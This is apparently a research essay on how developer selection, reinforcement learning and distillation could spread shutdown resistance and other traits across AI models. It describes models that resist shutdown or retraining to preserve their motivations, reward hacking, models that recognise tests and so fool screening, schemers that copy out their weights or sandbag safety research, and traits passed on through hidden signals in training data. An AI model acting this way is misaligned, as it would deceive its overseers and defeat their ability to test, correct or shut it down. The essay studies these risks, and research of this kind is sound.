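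Real developers respond to bad test results by changing the training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, gives Claude 3.7 as an example from the company's own work. Tests on partly trained versions showed signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic adjusted its usual fine-tuning and partly fixed the problem. A laboratory that finds shutdown resistance in its most capable checkpoint will probably try something similar before discarding it, so the transmission term could easily be the larger of the two.

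A one-point change is also hard to detect. If the laboratory runs 100 shutdown tests on each model, the fall from 6% to 5% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a change of that size in either direction. The laboratory would need about 2,450 tests per model for the fall to be twice its standard error.

### Screening against a trait that rises with capability

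The laboratory will make the same kind of choice again for the next model, and the one after that. Lande and Arnold's formula for correlated responses shows what happens if it keeps favoring capability. Measure both traits in standard deviations and suppose that

- *G*ᵣᵣ = 0.5, so half of the variance in resistance among checkpoints carries over to their successors;
- *G*ᵣ꜀ = 0.2, so the inherited parts of resistance and capability tend to rise together;
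- *β*꜀ = 1, so a checkpoint one standard deviation more capable than average, with average resistance, contributes twice as much as an average checkpoint. Keeping the most capable of four checkpoints produces a gradient of about this size.

The change in resistance per generation is then

*response*ᵣ = 0.5*β*ᵣ + 0.2 × 1

where *β*ᵣ is zero if the laboratory ignores its shutdown tests and negative if it uses them to screen checkpoints.

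| Gradient on resistance (*β*ᵣ) | Direct effect | Effect of selecting for capability | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no screening) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| −0.4 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

Without screening, resistance rises by a fifth of a standard deviation each generation. Given the spread among the four checkpoints above, that is about three quarters of a percentage point.

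The row for −0.3 matters for the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics. A laboratory in that position really does select against resistance. Of two equally capable checkpoints, it is less likely to build on the more resistant one, yet resistance still increases. Boudry and Friederich may be right that developers will screen against such traits, but the direction of the screening doesn't settle the outcome. Its strength relative to selection for capability also matters. Setting the response to zero gives the break-even point:

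*β*ᵣ = −(*G*ᵣ꜀ / *G*ᵣᵣ)*β*꜀ = −0.4*β*꜀

A laboratory that selects twice as hard for capability therefore has to screen twice as hard just to keep resistance level.

Screening also slows capability gains, because the correlation works in both directions. At *β*ᵣ = −0.4, it reduces the gain per generation by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. If *G*꜀꜀, the inherited variance in capability, is 0.5, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.42. A rival that doesn't screen would improve about a fifth faster, which is a simple version of the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes.

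All of this assumes that *G*ᵣ꜀ is positive. It could be negative if, for instance, more capable models were better at following an instruction to stop. If it were −0.2, resistance would fall by 0.2 per generation without any screening. If it were zero, even weak screening would reduce resistance. The sign could also differ between training methods.

The formula also assumes that effects add up, which they may not. OpenAI reported that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. Testing each change separately would not reveal such an effect.

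### Screening with a test that some models recognize

So far the laboratory has been able to measure resistance directly. Now suppose that some models can tell when they are in a shutdown test and resist less there. Each model's test score is its real resistance minus its test recognition (*e*), both measured in standard deviations. Because recognition lowers the score, the laboratory's screening gradient of −0.5 on the score amounts to a gradient of −0.5 on real resistance and +0.5 on recognition.

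Suppose also that recognition is partly inherited (*G*ₑₑ = 0.4), that more capable models are better at it (*G*ₑ꜀ = 0.3), and that it doesn't covary with resistance. Then

*response*ᵣ = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.05

*response*ₑ = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = +0.50

change in tested score = −0.05 − 0.50 = −0.55

Real resistance falls, but the score falls eleven times as much. After five generations at the same rates, the score would have improved by 2.75 standard deviations, while real resistance would have fallen by only 0.25.

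The screen produces only 0.2 of the 0.5 rise in recognition. The other 0.3 comes from selection for capability. Without screening, real resistance would rise by 0.2 and recognition would still rise by 0.3, so the tested score would fall by 0.1. The laboratory would see slightly better results on its shutdown tests while its models became more resistant.

Two of the assumptions favor the laboratory. The first is that recognition and resistance don't covary. If their inherited parts had a covariance of just 0.1, rewarding recognition would raise resistance by 0.05 and cancel the improvement. The second is that the laboratory penalizes a difference in score as heavily as it would penalize the same difference in real resistance. If it instead sets its strictness relative to how widely the scores vary, variation in recognition weakens selection against real resistance. If the two traits vary equally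 and independently among checkpoints, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, the gradient on real resistance weakens to −0.35, and resistance rises by about 0.02.

Models do sometimes recognize tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

Harris proved a related result for a model in which an AI's fitness is the sum of a contribution from capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under certain conditions, evolution maximizes both. Harris treats the two as independent, whereas in the laboratory recognition of tests also rises because it comes with capability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated measures instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for fooling people but would do little for this laboratory, because a model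 may also recognize an automated shutdown test.

Repeated testing creates a similar problem within a single generation. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model during training, looking for the cause of any warning sign, rewinding the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and trying again. Anthropic acknowledges that each round applies some selection pressure against the tests. If a model passes only after many rounds, the developer may have selected one that evades the tests. The essay suggests that a developer with many different, excellent tests might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with two or three tests could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

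The essay also notes that the danger depends on how common misalignment was to begin with. Suppose the tests catch 90% of resistant models and pass every model that isn't resistant. If half of all training attempts produce a resistant model, then out of 100 attempts, 50 good models and 5 resistant ones pass, so 9% of the models that pass are resistant. If 95 out of 100 attempts produce a resistant model, only 5 good models pass, along with an average of 9.5 resistant ones, and the share rises to 66%. The developer can't directly observe which situation it is in, but the number of attempts it needs is a clue. On average, it would take about two attempts to get a pass in the first case and about seven in the second. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual pass, even if the tests are just as accurate.

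Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-deployment audit on models with known faults. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, so the result has little bearing on models that recognize tests.

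Several kinds of evidence should help, unless the same ability defeats all of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also took real conversations from an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often it behaved badly. Real conversations are presumably harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios. The method is limited for measuring shutdown resistance, because few users try to shut a model down in the middle of a conversation.

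### Keeping one checkpoint out of eight

The response formula gives an average over many choices, but a laboratory that builds on a single checkpoint makes only one choice per generation. Suppose the laboratory keeps the most capable of eight checkpoints, and that capability and resistance are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2.

The most capable of eight checkpoints is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in capability, so its expected resistance is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. But a correlation of 0.2 explains little of the variation in resistance, so the kept checkpoint's resistance varies around that expected value with a standard deviation of 0.99. It has about a 61% chance of above-average resistance, compared with 50% for a checkpoint chosen at random.

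The next model inherits the chosen checkpoint's level of resistance, high or low, to the extent that this trait carries over. In nearly four cases out of ten, the laboratory would pick a checkpoint with below-average resistance, even though its procedure favors resistance on average. The laboratory would have to make about 33 independent choices before the average resistance of the checkpoints it kept was 95% likely to be above the mean.

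Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints instead of the best of eight only raises the probability that the winner has above-average resistance from 61% to just under 70%. Drift depends mainly on how many checkpoints developers keep. If 20 laboratories each kept the most capable of their own eight, the average resistance of the 20 winners would be above the mean about 90% of the time. That assumes the laboratories choose independently, which is doubtful for companies that use similar data and copy each other's methods.

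A single case is therefore weak evidence. If a company keeps a checkpoint with above-average resistance, the odds that the correlation is 0.2 rather than zero rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

The calculation also treats the eight checkpoints as independent draws, but snapshots from one training run are likely to resemble each other. During the post-training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the same 41 questions to checkpoints at regular intervals, on topics such as autonomy and the retirement of models. The model's views settled early and none changed direction afterwards, whereas a small number of Claude Opus 5's views did. These interviews did not test how the checkpoints behave when faced with shutdown. If that behavior is equally stable, late checkpoints from the same run differ little in resistance, and the developer's choice among them matters little.

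### Choosing a method before choosing a checkpoint

Training methods may vary more than checkpoints from one run do, and developers select among methods too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), subtitled "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine", argues that progress comes from the ability to keep improving on current models, not from any single model. It therefore treats the whole development process as something to optimize, including a framework for pretraining decisions and a recipe for reinforcement learning. A company that works this way may discard every checkpoint and still reuse the recipe for later models.

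Suppose laboratories use two methods equally often. Checkpoints from method A resist shutdown in 8% of tests on average and those from method B in 4%, so the overall average is 6%. Method A produces more capable models, so every laboratory adopts it. Each laboratory then has four checkpoints from method A, which resist shutdown in 5, 7, 8 and 12% of tests, and keeps the one at 5%.

Applying the Price equation to the methods, and then again to the checkpoints within each method, gives a version with two levels of selection:

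Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) / *w̄* + E[Covₖ(*w*, *z*)] / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

*W* and *Z* are the average fitness and average resistance of each method's checkpoints. Covₖ is the covariance among the checkpoints of method *k*, and the E before the square bracket averages over the methods. The last term is transmission, as before.

Give method A a fitness of 1 and method B a fitness of 0, so that *w̄* = 0.5. The covariance between methods is (1 × 8 + 0 × 4)/2 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. Within method A, the kept checkpoint has a fitness of 4 and the other three have 0, which keeps the method's average at 1. The covariance there is 4 × 5/4 − 1 × 8 = −3. It is zero within method B, so the average over the two methods is −1.5. If the kept checkpoint passes on its resistance unchanged, then

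selection among methods = 1 / 0.5 = +2

selection among checkpoints = −1.5 / 0.5 = −3

transmission = 0

Δ*z̄* = 2 − 3 + 0 = −1

The laboratories select strongly against resistance when they choose among checkpoints, but the model they end up with, at 5%, is still more resistant than the average checkpoint from method B, which they gave up. Had they adopted B and kept a checkpoint three points below its average, they would have ended up at 1%. A study of checkpoint choice alone would miss this effect of choosing method A. Because the laboratories chose A for its capability, the choice of method was selection *of* resistance but not selection *for* it.

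The effects of the two kinds of choice may also differ in how long they last. Suppose the laboratories train the next generation from random weights, again with method A, and use nothing from the 5% checkpoint. The new checkpoints average 8% again. The transmission term is now +3, which cancels the selection among checkpoints, and the total change is +2. Careful screening of checkpoints would then have protected users of the current model without affecting the next generation, whereas the effect of choosing method A lasts as long as laboratories use it.

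A laboratory could screen methods directly by comparing the average resistance of the models each method produces. An average over several runs would depend less on chance than a single checkpoint's score, but full-scale training runs are expensive. Laboratories can try methods on small models first, though a small model may not be capable enough to show the resistance the same method would produce in a large one.

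## Which motivations survive a training run

A laboratory selects among whole models when it picks a checkpoint. Selection also happens earlier, inside a single model, while reinforcement learning changes its weights. The algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely, which also strengthens whatever computations led to them.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a cognitive pattern as a computation within a model that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change, and in how many situations, if the pattern were removed. A pattern is fit to the extent that the behavior it causes increases its influence in deployment. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions the model predicts will lead to a particular result, which can be as small as closing every open bracket.

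### Following a motivation through the causal graph

The main example is a coding agent whose reward in each training episode (one attempt at a task) is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In the causal graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests and the score, from these to the reward, and from the reward to influence in deployment. Further arrows lead to whatever that influence could bring about, such as long-term power. To estimate a motivation's fitness, one works out which actions it favors and follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the motivation's influence.

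Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each of ten tests it passes, but one test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A reward model adds up to 5 points, one of them for flattering the user. An agent motivated to write the code the user wanted passes nine tests and gets 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent motivated by reward gives the wrong answer that the faulty test accepts, flatters the user, and gets 15. Because the reward is flawed, selection favors the motivation to get reward over the one the developer intended.

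Other motivations also earn 15. An agent with a long-term goal would do the same things if it knew that only high-scoring models get deployed. So would an agent with two narrow habits, satisfying faulty tests and flattering people. Training rewards these agents equally, although they might behave very differently in deployment, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasizes.

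Training can also favor a motivation because its goal shares a cause with reward. An agent that wants a high number in the training logs will pass tests, because passing them raises both the logged number and the reward. If it learns to edit the logs directly, the edit won't raise its reward.

### What each motivation would lead a model to protect

Mallen and Shlegeris group the fittest motivations into three kinds. The first, fitness-seeking, includes both pursuing reward and pursuing influence in deployment. The table lists these two separately because their consequences for self-preservation are so different.

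| Motivation | Protects the running instance? | Protects the weights? | Protects the motivation itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Until it has the reward | No | No |
| Influence in deployment | Only if stopping would cost influence | While they carry the motivation | Yes |
| A long-term goal that requires deployment | Only if useful for the goal | Usually | Usually |
| A mixture of narrow drives | If one of the drives requires it | No | No |

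A model that pursues only reward on the current episode has no reason to care what happens to its weights afterwards. Developers could exploit this with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The model would accept, even knowing that they would then try to train the motivation away. It would resist shutdown only when an interruption would reduce its reward, and would stop on request if stopping scored better. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that much depends on how long the model thinks the episode lasts. If it treats a whole deployment as one episode, it has far more reason to keep running.

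An influence-seeking model would turn down the same offer, because accepting would lead to retraining. This is self-preservation in a strict sense, but the model is preserving its motivation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such a model as caring whether its current cognitive patterns are selected. The model might readily let any one instance be shut down, since resisting could get the whole model withdrawn. A strongly self-preserving model could therefore show no resistance to shutdown in a test.

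Mallen and Shlegeris define a schemer as a model that seeks deployment to serve a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. This model protects its motivation and its weights only while they are a good way to get paperclips. It might also copy its weights out of the company, bargain with its developers or deliberately do poor safety research. All of these put its deployment at risk, so schemers may not be quite as fit as they first appear.

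*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. The result relies heavily on that assumption, and a model with a mixture of narrow drives may have no such overall goal.

A narrow drive could lead to self-preservation, but it doesn't have to. An agent with a drive to keep working until every test passes might get around a shutdown command in the middle of a task, which would protect only the running instance. Staying on can be a cause of reward, because a stopped agent can't finish its task, or a result of reward, because a deployed model can pursue further goals. Training could turn staying on to finish a task into a habit that needs no instrumental reasoning at run time. The habit wouldn't be favored by itself, though, because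 an agent that kept running and did no work would score nothing.

### Why the fittest motivation may not win

A motivation's final influence also depends on its initial influence. Suppose the odds that it guides an action instead of a rival motivation start at 1 to 999, and its higher reward multiplies those odds by 1.05 with each training update. It then guides about 12% of actions after 100 updates and about 95% after 200. If the two motivations earn equal reward, the odds stay at 1 to 999 however long training lasts. In the coding example, three kinds of agent earned the same reward, 15, so other factors would decide between them.

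Pretraining and limited exploration both affect which motivations survive training. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining substantially influences how current models behave, even after reinforcement learning. Exploration matters because an algorithm can't strengthen an action the model never tries, which is probably why many models finish training without some profitable forms of reward hacking. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to which motivations a model tries out. They point to the success of inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit a shortcut, so that taking it no longer means disobeying.

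Simplicity may favor a single goal that applies everywhere over hundreds of narrow drives. Speed favors the narrow drives, since a habit needs less computation than working out how today's reward serves a distant goal. A reader objected that slowness matters only if it lowers the reward, which would make speed part of selection. The reply was that this holds for penalties on long answers, but a network's depth also limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, whatever the reward.

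The counting argument for scheming is that a vast number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to seek deployment, while there are far fewer ways to be a reward-seeker. Another reader replied that such arguments are invalid without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because a thousand possible goals add little to the probability of scheming if training would almost never produce any of them.

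There is some direct evidence that motivations change during a run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. At an earlier checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

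In Højmark and colleagues' coding-style tests, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader. This suggests that late checkpoints weren't simply responding more to any document, and it is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run. But the measure can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal, and only the second has a reason to avoid modification. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that reward training tended to amplify whichever motive already dominated, but this effect didn't extend to a separate benchmark for self-preservation.

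### How staying on could become an end in itself

A model may keep pursuing something after losing its original reason for doing so. Suppose a schemer seeks reward in training only so that it will be deployed and can make paperclips. If the paperclip goal never affects what the model should do in training, nothing maintains that part of its reasoning, and it may fade. The model could then become a reward-seeker or, as Redwood Research suggests, an influence-seeker that favors its own deployment for no further purpose.

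Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a different route, through the reward function. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. A system that learns from this choice could mistake the *value* of vegetables, which includes their later benefits, for their *reward*, which is what they are worth in themselves. Formally, a learned reward *r̂* conflates true reward *r* with value *V* if, apart from shifting and rescaling,

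*r̂* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*

where *β*, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states. In the common state, an agent gets a reward of 0 per step and can try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability *ε*. It then reaches a halfway state, where it gets a reward of −1 per step and can stay for any number of steps. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, gets a reward of *M*, and returns to the common state.

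Let *M* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every step in the halfway state and every step at the goal. Its average reward is (−1 + 100)/102 = 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the halfway state is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 per step, but staying halfway earns 5. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay halfway forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

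Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation has this effect in their example if *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. They also show that conflation can arise when people compare single steps and judge them by what is likely to follow, because a standard method of learning rewards from human choices then learns value instead of reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder, a step on the way to a key, and never completed the level.

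Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that its user wants to shut down. Steps toward shutdown have value as means, so a reward that conflates means with ends gives credit for them, and the agent can collect that credit indefinitely by never finishing. They call this treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but in their example the agent still stays on as a means of collecting reward.

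The same mistake could also reward an AI more directly for staying on. People may prefer a running assistant to a stopped one because a running assistant gets things done. If a reward model learned from those preferences that running is good in itself, training would favor a drive to keep running even with no work left. That would be selection *for* shutdown resistance, and the drive would protect the running instance. The effect may be small, since people who rate chat or code seldom compare a running assistant with a stopped one.

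### Selection between runs and after deployment

Developers add a second layer of selection when they inspect a trained model and decide whether to deploy it, retrain it or start again. Choosing among finished checkpoints is one form of this. Some motivations that do well in training do badly at inspection, such as reward-seeking, which earns the highest training score but fails a test that accurately identifies a model's motivations.

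Suppose a developer carries out 100 training runs and gives each resulting model an honest test. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| Main motivation | Runs | Chance of passing | Models that pass | Share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 50 | 10% | 5 | 10% |
| Influence in deployment | 10 | 90% | 9 | 18% |
| What the developer intended | 40 | 90% | 36 | 72% |

The test raises the share of models with the intended motivation from 40% to 72%. It also nearly doubles the share of influence-seeking models, which have the most direct reason to preserve their motivation. Repeating the test would remove more reward-seeking models but still leave one influence-seeking model for every four intended ones, because both kinds pass equally often.

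The 90% pass rate for influence-seeking models may be too high. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a model with hidden aims can mistake a test for a real opportunity and may get caught. But developers often retrain a model that fails. Redwood Research warns that a reward-seeking model trained against honest tests might just learn to disbelieve them. If training keeps producing visible misalignment, a developer has to either deploy the model anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind competitors.

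After deployment, selection can also act on text. If many instances share a memory, some notes will spread because they lead instances to repeat them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of cultural selection helps explain why xAI's chatbot Grok adopted a "MechaHitler" persona. A note with instructions to avoid shutdown could outlast the instance that wrote it, without any change to the weights. The note would disappear if the operator erased the memory, unless it had already entered a later model's training data.

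### Objections to the model

The definition of a motivation is so broad that it fits any behavior, because an AI can always be described as seeking the exact action it took in that exact situation. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge this and consider it useful, because it puts habits and goals in one framework. But it also makes behavior too easy to explain after the fact. Their model is most informative when it predicts different behavior from different motivations, as with the honest test.

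A reader argued that the most promising ways to shape motivations rely more on text than on reward. For instance, Anthropic trains models on documents about themselves, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. The reply was that much of this training also uses reinforcement learning, and that the causal graph can include other forms of selection. Still, the reader has a point, because training on a document can instil a disposition without rewarding any earlier behavior, and such a change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

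The order of events in training also matters. If a model tries a reward hack early, gets caught and never tries it again, it may never discover a subtler version, however much reward that version would have earned. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if this happens often, one can learn little about motivations from a graph of a single typical episode.

The most serious omission is reflection. A capable model may reason about its own motivations and change what it pursues, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepts that this might be the main cause of AI motivations. It isn't obvious how reflection would affect self-preservation. A model might see no point in a leftover drive to keep running and drop it, or find new reasons to keep it. Redwood Research thinks long-term goals are somewhat likely to prevail, because short-term goals give a model less reason to pass them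 on, but admits this is uncertain.

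## How dispositions pass from one model to the next

A motivation that prevails in one training run affects later models only if something carries it over. Reused weights, training data, reward models and specifications can do this. So can text about AI, because some of what people write about AI systems ends up in the next model's pretraining data. Some of these routes seem to preserve a disposition much better than others.

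### Continued training from the same weights

When a successor starts with its parent's weights, only further training can make the two differ. The largest study of such families, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and usually state which model they started from. Families vary greatly in size and shape. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

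Laufer and colleagues compared the models' listed licenses, languages, tasks and documentation. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose every child differs from its parent by the same shift *d*, plus its own random change with variance *σ*². The average squared difference is then *d*² + *σ*² between parent and child and 2*σ*² between siblings, so siblings are closer when the shared shift is larger than the typical random change.

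Several traits shifted in a consistent direction from parent to child models. Licenses became more permissive, sometimes in apparent violation of the parent's terms. About 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs differed in license, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English, and documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends. The changes occur between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and can be explained without competition between variants. The study covers labels and documents, so it provides no evidence about how the models behave.

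In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a behavioral trait, such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, and trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. One version used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give one answer than another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. With this training, traits often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, but mostly didn't when each generation started again from the original weights.

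This setup represents users who always prefer the newer model's answers, so it constantly selects for the trait. It is good evidence that weights can accumulate a trait that developers keep rewarding, but it doesn't show that a trait would grow without the reward.

### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers usually do this to pass on an ability, but the student can also acquire the teacher's other traits, even when the outputs seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes the version published in *Nature*.

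Cloud and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on the rest, and asked the student about its preferences. It named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, the student produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

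Transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. In a simplified version, teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in weights, *u*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Ju*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own change in weights is

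*v* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Ju*

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

*u* · *v* = *η*|*Ju*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. If the teacher's change was a small step toward loving owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves it in the same direction or has no effect on the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its step involves a different matrix, so the expression is no longer a square and the step could point toward the teacher's change or away from it. The theorem covers only one small step and does not predict how strong the effect will be.

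*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer to a shift in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. An instruction to love cats shifts them by roughly the same amount in the same direction on every prompt. This shift is a steering vector, and the student learns a similar one. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. For some animals, the vector couldn't change the model's stated preference, and those preferences didn't transfer either. A vector also affects which numbers a model writes, and this side effect differs from model to model, which would explain why a student with different weights can't learn the preference from the numbers.

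Abilities can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report the clearest exceptions to the same-model rule. They used Pythia, a family of small models that includes versions with different starting weights and different orders of pretraining data. For each combination, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

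| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The medians overstate the typical gain because they leave out students that didn't beat every control.

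Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. Preferences then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded the names from training, almost nothing transferred from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

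Researchers dispute how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with and 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%.

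*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank training, however, and Tang and colleagues also got it when training every weight of a small Pythia model. The effect therefore probably isn't only an artifact of LoRA, though there is better evidence that it is fragile. Even when transfer fails, the data may still carry the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered a teacher's hidden instructions from data that had barely changed the student.

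### How much remains after several generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the loss came in the first generation, and in later generations each student's rate was about 93% of its predecessor's.

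The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls without the usual system prompt. Vo and colleagues took the average difference between a student's activations and the base model's and added it to the base model. The base model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, also without the prompt. A disposition can therefore be present in a lineage even when a test in an unfamiliar context gives a score of zero.

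These rates are probably higher than usual, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages for how many usable numbers the teachers wrote. Eight teachers all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their outputs that passed the numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Teachers with the same trait therefore differed widely in fitness for a reason unrelated to the trait.

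When Roe and colleagues trained models on their predecessors' ordinary answers or documents, traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew in only 12 of the 270 runs with documents. In one case with ordinary answers, a trait that had grown faded instead when they added two examples to the original 24. In the rare cases where a trait grew, the models' writing generally got worse, which a developer would probably notice. In one run it degenerated into repeated emojis.

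König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained student models on harmless data, then compared the students' shift in behavior with the teacher's on 100 prompts from a test of harmful requests. The student's shift was 0.25 to 0.32 times the teacher's for Llama-2 beyond a threshold, and up to 0.61 times for Qwen2.5.

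Numbers like these determine how far steady selection can push a trait. Let *z* be the trait's excess over the base model, *h* the share of that excess that a successor keeps, and *S* the amount by which selection raises the excess in each generation. Then

*z*′ = *h*(*z* + *S*)

which levels off at *hS*/(1 − *h*). If selection adds one percentage point per generation, the excess levels off at about 0.4 points when *h* is 0.3, at 1.5 points when it is 0.6, and at 13 points when it is 0.93. If developers copy the weights and nothing removes the trait, *h* is 1 and the excess keeps growing by a point per generation for as long as the candidates still vary. The same policy for choosing models could thus have negligible or very large effects, depending on the route of inheritance.

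### Ordinary distillation, reward models and specifications

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) examines a disposition with higher stakes than a preference for owls, the willingness to risk harming humans. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept this risk and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly. They then trained smaller models on the answers and tested those models in scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its objective and human safety.

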